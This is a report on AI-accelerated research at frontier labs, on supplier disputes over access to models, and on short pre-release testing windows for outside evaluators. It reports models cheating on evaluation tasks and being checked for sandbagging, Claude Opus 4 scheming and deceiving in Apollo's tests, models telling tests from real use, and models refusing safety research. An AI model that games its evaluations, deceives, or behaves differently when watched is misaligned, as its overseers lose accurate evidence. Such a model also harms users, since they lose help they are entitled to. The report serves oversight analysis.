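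Perplexity is also only a partial measure of what a finished model can do, because it leaves out the effects of later training that teaches models to solve problems and write code (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Broad capability indexes did not show the same break as OpenAI's perplexity data. In December METR hypothesized that this gap may arise because models differ in how well they use longer outputs (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). Comparing the sevenfold figure with METR's twofold estimate for Anthropic therefore does not show that OpenAI is moving faster.

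In October the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a better training method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compares the models' results with a recent technique by human researchers, which the models had never seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time, and their best result achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement.

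The result covers only one technique, and Epoch did not test any unreleased models the companies had at the time. Still, it fits METR's finding about autonomous work. AI could double a company's speed by running the experiments while people still supplied most of the best ideas. This loop would be weaker than one in which AI also supplied the ideas, because human researchers would remain a bottleneck.

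There is now fairly good evidence that AI speeds up research inside these companies, but much weaker evidence that any one company is using it to get further ahead of the others. METR's estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included all developers' models. Anthropic may have been gaining on the rest, but METR says that Anthropic's earlier scores may instead have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

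### How much of this outsiders could see

Outsiders did find out that Anthropic's research had accelerated, but mostly because the company chose to give METR access, and some of the evidence came from models the public could not use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone looking only at public models could reasonably have seen a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. He says the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Nostalgebraist disagrees that the internal models were needed to see the change, since public models already show it in late 2025. Both may be partly right, because the public data are so sparse that they fit either a one-off jump or a lasting change of speed.

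Anthropic's public statements also lagged behind what it knew. Its public risk report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. A private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just below two, and that it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that report.

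The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Policymakers who read only the public version had little reason to suspect this until November, when METR published its review.

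Even then, Anthropic withheld from readers a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a real commercial reason, and the company still let METR publish its main conclusions. But it means developers may have more reason to hide evidence the more useful it is for judging the loop.

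### Reasons to release and reasons to hold back

Revenue is the strongest reason to release a model. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini business, grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. Sales pay for more chips, which researchers can use for experiments and larger training runs. A company that kept every good model private would get more from each one in its own research, but would need another way to pay for the next. Investors also want growth, and customers can move to a rival with a better public model.

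But a developer also has reason to keep a model private and use it for its own research. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, ask, "Why give competitors the same tools that could accelerate your own research?" They note that Google already had a coding assistant for its engineers that it had trained on company data and did not sell. The fear that rivals will copy a released model is another reason to withhold it.

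Serving customers also takes up chips that a developer could use for its own research. As computing power becomes scarcer, the developer has to weigh one use against the other. Stix and colleagues think that sales revenue may eventually "pale in comparison" with the gains from using the best systems internally, especially if companies believe that whoever builds human-level AI first will win the whole market.

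At the end of 2026, the leading companies were still selling strong models, and their revenue was rising several-fold a year. The financial advantage of keeping a model for internal use would have to be very large to outweigh that growth, and larger still if a close rival was ready to take the customers.

A developer can sell models and still keep some capabilities private. It can hold back only its best model, as Anthropic does with Model 2, or sell a strong model with filters that block some AI research, like those on Claude Fable 5. In the comments on *Model access for third-parties*, a METR employee wrote that always having to work under Fable's safeguards would badly hurt METR's ability to measure AI research skills. Another commenter knew of programmes that relax cybersecurity restrictions for approved users, but of none that do the same for AI research.

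With such filters, the developer may keep an advantage in AI research, the use that matters most to the feedback loop, even after public release ends its exclusive use of the model. Rivals could buy access to the model to write a billing system, but they could not use it to design its successor if the filters work. There may be good safety reasons for this restriction, since it could stop a careless company from speeding up its own research, but it also protects the developer's lead.

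Keeping a model private can also make it a target for theft. Delaney and Acharya point out that a thief who wants the best available system must take it before release, and that a stolen research model could help a rival country build its own successors. Private models become more attractive to thieves the longer a company uses them to stay ahead.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

This competition can weaken a developer's promise of restraint, as Anthropic's change of policy shows. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if it could not yet make them safe enough. The version it adopted in February 2026 no longer required it to pause regardless of what other developers did.

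Anthropic reasoned that a pause by one company would not stop the others. It expected that developers with weaker safeguards would set the pace, and that a company that had fallen behind would have less influence and be less able to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training models while competitors pressed ahead. In place of the old commitment, the company promised more openness, including regular risk reports. It would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

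Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, found the change understandable but told the magazine that he worried about losing a fixed tripwire, because danger could then build up slowly without ever reaching a point that made anyone stop. A harsher statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety in November, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited the February decision as one of their reasons.

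Anthropic is right that if one of several closely matched companies paused, it would probably lose its position and delay the field only a little. But every one of those companies can make the same argument, and each one that continues gives the others another reason to continue. The remaining promise to delay is also hard to apply, because nobody can easily tell who is leading while each company keeps its best models private.

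The new policy relied more on openness, but METR's May review found that the first risk report under it did not adequately support its own conclusion about automated research. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Cotra read METR's assessment a few days later and thought Anthropic had already met the threshold.

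In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown that rivals would join. In December, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's and said he was eager to work on shared measures. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that developers agree on capability limits and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Even sharing the data for such an agreement helps competitors. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

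## Software firms that depend on a supplier they compete with

Most businesses that use AI pay a developer for access to a frontier model, rather than training one, and build a product around it. Sometimes the developer sells a similar product. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, became popular by offering programmers models from several companies. It competes with two of its suppliers: OpenAI, which makes the coding tool Codex, and Anthropic, which makes Claude Code. Unlike rival developers, software firms can usually use only the models their suppliers choose to sell them.

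### The supplier's advantages

A supplier knows roughly when its next model will come out and what it will do well. A customer without that knowledge may spend months building around a weakness that the next model removes. In August 2025, Delaney and Acharya noted that OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level in the most prestigious mathematics competition, and that the public would not get it for months. Until then, outsiders knew the model existed but could not build with it.

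The supplier can also design its product around the model before launch. A coding tool consists of a model and a harness, which is the software that chooses what the model reads, runs its commands and checks the results. A harness that suits one model may hinder the next. The market research firm IDC expects companies that develop both parts together to gain performance advantages that separate companies would struggle to match (*OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding*, 2026). If the supplier's product team gets the model 70 days before release, a customer that gets it on release day starts adapting its harness ten weeks behind.

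The supplier's computers process its customers' requests. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise business customers not to train on their data by default, so a supplier should not be learning directly from a rival's work. But billing records alone show the supplier how much each customer uses its models, how fast that use is growing and which models the customer prefers. That may be enough to show that a customer's product is worth imitating. There seems to be no public evidence of whether suppliers' product teams use the records this way.

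The supplier also sets both its customer's largest cost and the price of its own competing product. Anthropic sells Claude either by subscription or by the token, a small piece of text. A personal blog post, Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026), complains that the subscription is cheaper but covers only Anthropic's own tools. People who use Claude through another company's tool pay by the token. A rival tool may therefore cost heavy users more than Claude Code, even if its maker adds no markup.

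In *The Power of Defaults*, Palazzolo describes Cursor and similar firms as hurting because OpenAI and Anthropic had mostly held their prices steady instead of cutting them. Constantin (2026) reported in *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* that some business customers moved to Anthropic's Claude Code after Cursor raised its prices in 2026.

Anthropic may have imposed some of its restrictions because it was short of computing power, rather than to hold back competitors, as The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* suggests. When it obtained more, it doubled Claude Code's five-hour usage limits on its paid plans and substantially raised the limits for customers who build on its most capable Opus models. Because the extra capacity helped outside firms too, these changes are consistent with a shortage. However, a shortage does not explain why a subscription covers Claude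 Code but excludes a rival harness that does the same work.

### Anthropic and Windsurf

The supplier can also stop selling. In spring 2025, news reports said OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, a maker of AI coding software, for about $3 billion. When Anthropic launched Claude 4 on 22 May, Windsurf did not get direct access to it. The competing tools Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot apparently did, according to The American Bazaar.

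Anthropic also withdrew nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to the older Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models in early June, with less than a week's notice. Windsurf said it had always been willing to pay for the capacity. It warned that Anthropic's conduct would "harm many in the industry, not just Windsurf", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025).

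Anthropic at first said it was reserving capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, then confirmed that OpenAI's reported takeover of Windsurf was the main reason. According to The Decoder, he said selling Claude to OpenAI would be "odd", but he also mentioned limited computing power. Neither company had confirmed the purchase, and Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic (update)* (2025) pointed out that Windsurf was still independent as far as anyone outside knew.

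Windsurf removed direct access to the Claude 3 models for its free and trial users and offered them Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a discount. Users could still use Claude in Windsurf by buying their own access from Anthropic and entering the key. Within days, Windsurf found other providers that could run the older models for it, but none that could run Claude 4, according to *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*.

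OpenAI's deal to buy Windsurf collapsed in July 2025. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, and Cognition, the maker of Devin, bought what remained of the company. Less than eight weeks after Claude 4's launch, Cognition announced that Windsurf again had full access to the latest Claude models. Anthropic's worry about supplying OpenAI was reasonable, but Windsurf had lost full access because of a takeover that did not happen.

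### OpenAI and Cursor

In January 2026, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, reportedly called an "emergency" staff meeting and said that the company needed to build its own model. The Executive Brief's *Michael Truell told Cursor to cancel meetings* attributes this to employees' accounts and links it to the rise of Claude, but it is weak evidence of what happened in a private meeting.

Cursor then found a partner with a frontier model. In June, SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion. The deal was meant to help them compete with Claude Code, Codex and other coding agents, Fortune (2026) reported, and the two companies had already spent months training a model together. They released Grok 4.5 in July.

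SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would not provide its forthcoming model, Astra, at all. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says that the company could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. It also says that Twitter, after Musk bought it, broke a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

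OpenAI also said it acted when it did because its contract allowed it to cancel only for a limited period after Cursor changed owners, and it could have lost that right by waiting to see how SpaceX behaved. The 76 days' notice was the most the contract allowed, and far more than Windsurf got.

Musk responded that he "couldn't care less". Truell was more conciliatory and said Cursor was talking to OpenAI, according to Shah and Kalia in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Within hours, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown announced that his company would provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor.

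Anthropic had cut off Windsurf because a competitor might buy it, yet it increased its support for Cursor after a competitor had bought it. IDC thinks the likely reason is that Anthropic wanted access to SpaceX's computing power. If that is right, a software firm's continued access to a supplier's models depends partly on whether its owner has something the supplier needs, and few software firms have such an owner.

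On 12 November, OpenAI extended the deadline instead of carrying out its threat. On 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the editor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* that the deal covers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, and adds protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs. OpenAI credited technical progress by both companies but gave few details.

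The outcome supports OpenAI's claim that misuse was a real concern, because a company that wanted only to weaken a competitor to Codex would have had little reason to return. The dispute still put Cursor behind, since its agreement to offer Astra came 90 days after the model's limited release.

### Terms that bar competing use

OpenAI complained that xAI had used distillation to train Grok on the outputs of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers to "use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Anthropic's commercial terms are broader, barring customers from using its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". Google has a similar rule for developers who use Gemini, and OpenAI pointed out that xAI's terms resemble OpenAI's.

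Coding tools are an especially rich source of training material because they produce a steady stream of a model's attempts to write, repair and review software, sorted by task. IDC argues that OpenAI therefore had grounds to worry once one company owned both Cursor and Grok, but notes that nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing OpenAI's models. When programmers use their own API keys instead of Cursor's, each has a direct contract with OpenAI, which makes misuse easier to trace.

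Read literally, Anthropic's terms would bar Cursor from using its models, since Cursor competes with Claude Code. Anthropic plainly does not apply them that way, and large customers often negotiate their own contracts. But broad terms give the supplier considerable freedom to decide when a customer has become a competitor.

Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025, Wired reported. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had breached its terms by using Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models was standard industry practice, and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's. Anthropic said it would continue to allow access for benchmarking and safety tests.

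The terms also make it harder for a software firm to stop depending on its supplier. The firm could train its own model, but its best training material may be the thousands of good answers it has already bought from that supplier. If the terms bar it from using those answers, it has to rely on its users' own work, an open-weight model or a partner with a frontier model. That gives an established software firm another reason to seek a buyer like SpaceX.

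### Early access for chosen customers

Suppliers do give some customers a model before its public release. OpenAI, for example, gave some customers GPT-5.2 several weeks early. Security partners, such as those in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, get access for a different purpose, to find and fix weaknesses in important software.

Commercial testers seem to be mostly large or well-known customers whose products will show the model at its best. They give the developer bug reports and examples of real work that its own staff might not think to try. They often provide praise for the launch page too, as the legal-software firm Harvey did for Astra, and they can offer the model in their products on the day it launches.

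OpenAI's prompting guide for GPT-5, published in August 2025, describes what Cursor did as an early tester. Cursor found that the model wrote too many status updates for the user but produced code that was too terse. Cursor set the model to give short answers in general but told it to write more fully when coding. Cursor also found that an instruction to gather information thoroughly, which had helped older models, made GPT-5 search too much on small tasks, so it softened the wording.

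These small adjustments may take only a few weeks, but a competitor without early access would have to make them after launch, while its customers were already comparing the two products. Redesigning a product around a new ability could take longer, and the supplier's own team can start as soon as the company begins using the model internally.

A firm that hopes to get the next model early also has a reason not to criticise the current one in public or compete too hard with its supplier's product. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish rules for choosing commercial testers, so a firm that is left out cannot easily tell whether the reason was capacity, security or competition.

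### What competition authorities have done

In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. At this earlier step in the supply chain, the AI developers depend on cloud companies that rent them computing power, invest in them and also build their own AI models.

The staff found that the cloud companies had gained shares of the developers' revenue or profit and some rights to be consulted or to exercise control. The developers had to spend much of the cloud companies' investment on those companies' computing services. The staff warned that such deals could reduce other firms' access to computing power and engineers, make it harder for developers to change suppliers, and give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others lack. They did not conclude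 that anyone had broken the law. Software firms have similar worries about model suppliers.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in March 2025 that it could not investigate the Microsoft and OpenAI partnership as a merger, because it found that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it. Merger law is also poorly suited to disputes like Windsurf's, which arise from an ordinary supply contract.

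In December 2025, the European Commission began investigating Meta for barring other companies' AI assistants from WhatsApp, where Meta offers its own. The same month, the Italian competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the policy in Italy. Like Windsurf, the excluded firms depended on a competitor, but they needed access to its users rather than its model.

EU law also makes it easier for customers to change cloud providers, but those rules don't help customers whose supplier stops serving them, as Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*. Cursor had to rely on the notice period in its contract.

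A general complaint would also be difficult because European law restricts refusals to supply mainly when the supplier is dominant, and American courts seldom force a company to deal with a competitor. Several developers sell good coding models, so none is clearly dominant. A complaint would be stronger if one developer's model were so far ahead that a software firm could not compete without it.

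### Switching suppliers

For now, many customers can switch to another model supplier. Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* reported that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to Truell, and that Cursor also offered models from Anthropic, Google and SpaceX. Truell had an obvious reason to play down the loss, but Cursor would still have had a product to sell even if OpenAI's share had been much higher. Firms that rely on a single supplier would have had far more trouble.

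Competition also gives suppliers a reason to treat customers well. Palazzolo describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as courting app developers, because supplying an app's default model can bring in a lot of business. Some businesses have stopped paying for either Cursor or Claude Code and use open-source harnesses instead. Constantin reports that this cut AI coding bills by 97% in the best case. The option to switch limits how much any supplier can charge for routine work.

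Open-weight models offer more lasting protection, since no supplier can withdraw a copy that a firm already has, but they are some months behind the best closed models. A firm whose customers want reliable help with ordinary tasks may not mind the delay. One that sells to professional programmers could lose them to whichever tool has the newest model.

There is no good evidence that early access has decided a market. Cursor grew into a company worth $60 billion while buying models from its competitors, which suggests that a firm can survive the disadvantage. But it also chose to sell itself to a company with its own model, so its managers may not have expected to survive indefinitely. The customers who left Cursor for Claude Code in 2026 did so after a price rise, and nothing suggests that they left because Anthropic's tool had a model sooner. IDC found in September that no company had a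 decisive lead in AI coding tools.

Two of these disputes could give a rough measure of how much delayed access to a model hurts a software firm. Windsurf went without direct access to Claude 4 for several weeks while its rivals had it, and OpenAI withheld Astra from Cursor for much of the autumn. User gains and losses during those periods would help to show the effect, although takeover news was unsettling customers at the same time. Neither Windsurf nor Cursor appears to have published these figures.

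## Outside testing in the days before release

Software firms with early access to a model want to make their products work with it, while independent testers want to know whether it could do serious harm. Two of the best-known independent groups are METR and Apollo Research, and the British government has its own testers at the UK AI Security Institute. In the cases with published dates, these testers had between three working days and about three weeks to test a model.

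### How a test works

In November 2025, METR published a dated log of its work on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November. The next day it got a second connection that showed the model's reasoning, and sent OpenAI a list of questions about the model's training. Another checkpoint arrived on 7 November, and OpenAI gave its most important answers on 10 November. On 11 November, OpenAI told METR that the second checkpoint was final. On 12 November, it warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November.

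A tester first has to connect the model to a harness. A poor harness can make a strong model look weak, so testers try several, along with different instructions and amounts of computing power, a process called elicitation. METR allowed the model up to 32 million tokens per attempt and found little benefit beyond five million. It also tried OpenAI's Codex harness, which seemed to do considerably worse than METR's, although METR could not complete an exact comparison during the assessment.

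Then the tester runs the tasks. METR used 170 tasks, mostly in software, and had estimates of how long each would take a skilled person. It used the results to calculate the model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max this was about 2 hours 40 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to almost six hours.

That figure depends on people reading what the model did. An AI monitor checked 385 of the runs for cheating, such as exploiting a bug in the test instead of solving the problem, and flagged 27. METR's staff read those and judged that 14 were actual cheating. Counting the 14 as failures cut the estimate by about an hour. Staff also read many failed runs and found seven tasks that were broken or ambiguous. Leaving those tasks out would have raised the estimate to about three and a half hours. None of this changed METR's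 conclusion that the model posed a low risk.

By the following summer, such decisions mattered much more. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model was caught cheating more often than any public model METR had tested on the same harness. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but relied partly on OpenAI's scores on other benchmarks and on the long-term trend.

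More computers can shorten the runs, because many tasks can run at once. They help less with reading transcripts, because people have to decide what counts as cheating. The slowest step is probably writing new tasks, since someone has to design each one, check that it works and estimate how long people need for it. METR said in November 2025 that it had very few tasks that would take a person more than 20 hours. A tester who discovers during a two-week test that the tasks are too easy cannot replace them in time.

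The last step is agreeing on what the tester may publish. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve both of these METR reports.

### Testing periods and the 20-day standard

The blogger miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* compiles statements about testing periods from system cards and testers' reports. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it. The entries for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 4.6 match METR's report and Anthropic's system card, respectively. The table cites the compilation for figures taken only from it.

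The weekday counts include the first and last days and ignore public holidays. "US centre" means the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and SecureBio is a group that tests for biological risks.

| Model | Tester | Testing period | Weekdays | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | METR | 3–9 September 2024 | 5 | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days, early 2025 | 5 | miclchen |
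| o3 and o4-mini | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR), spring 2025 | 10–15 | miclchen |
| GPT-5 | METR | 10 July–1 August 2025, to preliminary results | 17 | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK institute | Under a week, from 22 September 2025 | 5 at most | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | 4–14 November 2025, to draft report | 9 | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK institute | 8 days from 13 November 2025 | 6 | miclchen |
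| Claude Opus 4.5 | US centre | One week | 5 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK institute | 3 working days, early 2026 | 3 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | US centre | One week, early 2026 | 5 | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 2–9 April 2026 | 6 | miclchen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | Not given in METR's report, June 2026 | Unknown | METR |
| Claude Opus 5 | UK institute | Not given in its cyber findings, July 2026 | Unknown | Anthropic |

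Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, agree to give testing teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, fix bugs, run the tests and analyse the results. Under the Code, "at least 20 business days" is appropriate for most systemic risks, its term for large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. Outside testers are supposed to get adequate time on the same terms.

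All 11 dated periods were shorter than 20 weekdays, and six lasted a working week or less. Comparing them with the Code's 20 days is a little unfair to developers, because the Code dates from July 2025 and several of the tests are older. The Code also gives 20 days as an example, and allows for differences in risk and in the novelty of the method. A tester who repeats an established set of tasks on a slightly better model may need much less time. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluators, says that "substantially novel systems" often need at least 20 business days.

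The table covers only tests whose length someone disclosed, so they may not be typical of the industry. A period of access can also overstate the time a tester spends working. Even so, there is no sign that testers got more time as models became more capable. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol lists the kinds of access METR had but not how long it lasted, and a sentence giving the dates would be easy to add.

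### GPT-5 and the six days left for a response

The longest period in the table still left little time to act on the results. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025, 28 days before OpenAI released the model on 7 August. It shared preliminary results on 1 August, after 22 days, so any response had to take six days or less to meet the timing condition.

In six days a company can tighten a filter, rewrite part of a system card or postpone the launch, but it could hardly retrain the model and have outsiders test it again. If METR had taken 20 business days, starting on 10 July, it would have finished on 6 August, the day before release. The Code's 20 days are for assessment only, so a developer that wants time to respond has to give access earlier.

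METR found that GPT-5 was unlikely to pose the risks it had tested for, so no emergency response was needed. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said that "increased access" and better testing methods had made the evaluation more meaningful than earlier ones, according to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that reviewing the model's reasoning helped the organisation judge whether GPT-5 was deliberately underperforming. METR concluded that this was unlikely, though the review also found many cases of cheating.

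### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

Sometimes a tester cannot reach a conclusion before release. Apollo Research received an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and a second one the following Monday. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, 12 days after the first checkpoint arrived. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated it had less testing time than these dates suggest.

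Apollo looked for signs of misalignment and found nothing egregious in preliminary tests, but the model's outputs often mentioned that it might be in a test. A model may behave well only when its situation resembles a test. Apollo believed it could learn little more without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop, so it declined to give a formal assessment. In a summary it co-wrote for Anthropic's system card, Apollo said its work "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6".

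The UK institute tested an early snapshot of the same model for three working days and did report findings. It gave the model tasks to see whether it would sabotage AI safety research, and found no instance of sabotage. The model mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions. But when the institute showed it two conversations and asked which was the test, it was right 80% of the time. The institute warned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and that the model might behave differently in real use.

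The two groups' different decisions are understandable. The institute could answer a narrow question with its task set and list the limits of the answer. Apollo thought it would need new experiments to say anything useful about alignment. It was right to decline, because readers could easily have mistaken a weak formal report for approval. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the statement, but it still released the model without Apollo's assessment, relying mainly on its own evidence.

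Research between releases can reduce this problem. When the institute tested Claude Opus 5 that summer, it used new methods, based on research with Anthropic and others, to make its tests more realistic. Opus 5 seldom mentioned being tested, but when asked to compare a test conversation with a real one, it could still tell which was which 95% of the time.

Anthropic's own testers were also short of time. They used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that was testing it, analyse results and fix problems "under time pressure". Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence its own evaluation, though the company did not think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6. Anthropic also skipped three of the 40 challenges in a public cybersecurity benchmark because of technical and timing constraints.

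### What developers let testers see

Many testers work on unfinished models. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and the UK institute had early checkpoints of Opus 4.6 and Opus 5. The institute later confirmed that its conclusions about Opus 4.6 appeared to hold for the final version.

Safeguards can also hide a model's abilities. If a model refuses a dangerous task, the tester learns little about whether it could have done the task. A criminal might find a way around the refusal, and someone who stole the model could remove it. Under the Code, testers should therefore have access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol as well as a "railfree" version. The UK institute ran its alignment tests on Opus 5 without external safety classifiers.

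Other testers have had less access. In the comments on *Model access for third-parties*, someone answering for Apollo wrote that Apollo did not have access to a version of Claude Fable 5 without the filters on AI research, although Anthropic had already released the model.

Testers also want to read the model's unedited reasoning, which may reveal cheating or deliberate underperformance. OpenAI allowed this for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but without the usual arrangement to delete METR's data immediately. Under such terms, the developer could see the tester's private tasks. Under the Code, developers should not store or analyse test runs without the tester's permission. METR examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning and considered the sample too small for confident conclusions.

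Testers need some information that they cannot get from the model itself. OpenAI assured METR that it had not artificially suppressed the model's relevant abilities or directly trained it to hide misaligned reasoning. It also said it knew of no evidence that would contradict METR's main results. METR assumed these statements were true and did not verify them. Its assessment therefore depended partly on OpenAI's honesty, and two weeks would have been very little time to check OpenAI's answers.

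### Confidentiality and goodwill

METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, with an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the reports only for confidential information. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review, and that it could freely publish whatever did not depend on private information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on such information. METR tells readers not to treat its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

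METR takes no payment for these tests, though developers supply access and tokens, some of which it uses for other research. A developer could stop cooperating. In the forum comments, a METR employee described the organisation as "not very adversarial" towards developers in everyday work, and said it has leverage it does not use. The employee guessed that if developers withheld access METR needed, it would complain to them and later say so in its report, and that it would also tell the government if the missing access meant it could not rule out an imminent catastrophe.

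Testers may have reasons to keep quiet about good access. One commenter suggested that hackers might target a group known to have special access, and that other groups would ask the developer for the same access. Another replied that testers should not make the developers' arguments for them, since a company can easily refuse extra requests. The second commenter has the better argument, because if testers never disclose their access, nobody can tell whether it is adequate. A published account of good access also shows other groups what to ask for.

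Dependence on developers' goodwill does not seem to have stopped METR from criticizing them. METR publicly criticized Anthropic in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, and Anthropic continued to work with it afterward, including on a September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. Such dependence is more likely to silence a small or new group that a developer could drop without anyone noticing.

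Developers also choose whom to invite. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluation reports from partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic, but no evaluation of a Google model. METR tested several models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement, which it could do only once the models were available. Anthropic reports that METR's testing of Claude Fable 5.1 was consistent with Anthropic's own view of the model's research abilities, but METR's list has no separate report on that testing, so readers depend on Anthropic's account of what METR found.

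### Whether outside findings change a release

There are few public examples of this. The best known concerns Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. Apollo had tested an early snapshot, found that it schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised against deploying it. Anthropic released a later version and said it had largely fixed the problem. Its own staff had observed similar behaviour, so the company might have made the changes anyway, but Apollo at least reported its findings while Anthropic could still alter the model.

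Other findings have had smaller or later effects. The UK institute found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often refused to help with AI safety research. Anthropic then tested for the kind of refusal that an earlier institute audit had found. In the institute's tests, Opus 4.6 refused 26% of the time, compared with about 60% for the two older models. During its week with Opus 4.6, the US centre found previously unknown flaws in other companies' and open-source software, and planned to report them to the maintainers.

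Outside tests can also produce findings that qualify the developer's own. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was weaker at cybersecurity than Mythos 5, mainly because it was much worse at turning software flaws into working attacks. The UK institute found the two models similarly capable of attacking a small, weakly defended business network once inside it. In one simulation, Opus 5 completed the whole attack in eight of ten attempts. The results are compatible because the tests measured different skills. Anthropic published both results and released Opus 5 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's but more permissive for finding flaws in source code.

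Most outside reports have been reassuring, so the lack of delayed releases does not prove that developers ignore testers. Developers also seldom say which changes they made because of outside advice. The stronger criticism is that a tester who found a problem on the last day would have had no power to delay the launch.

### Why the testing periods are short

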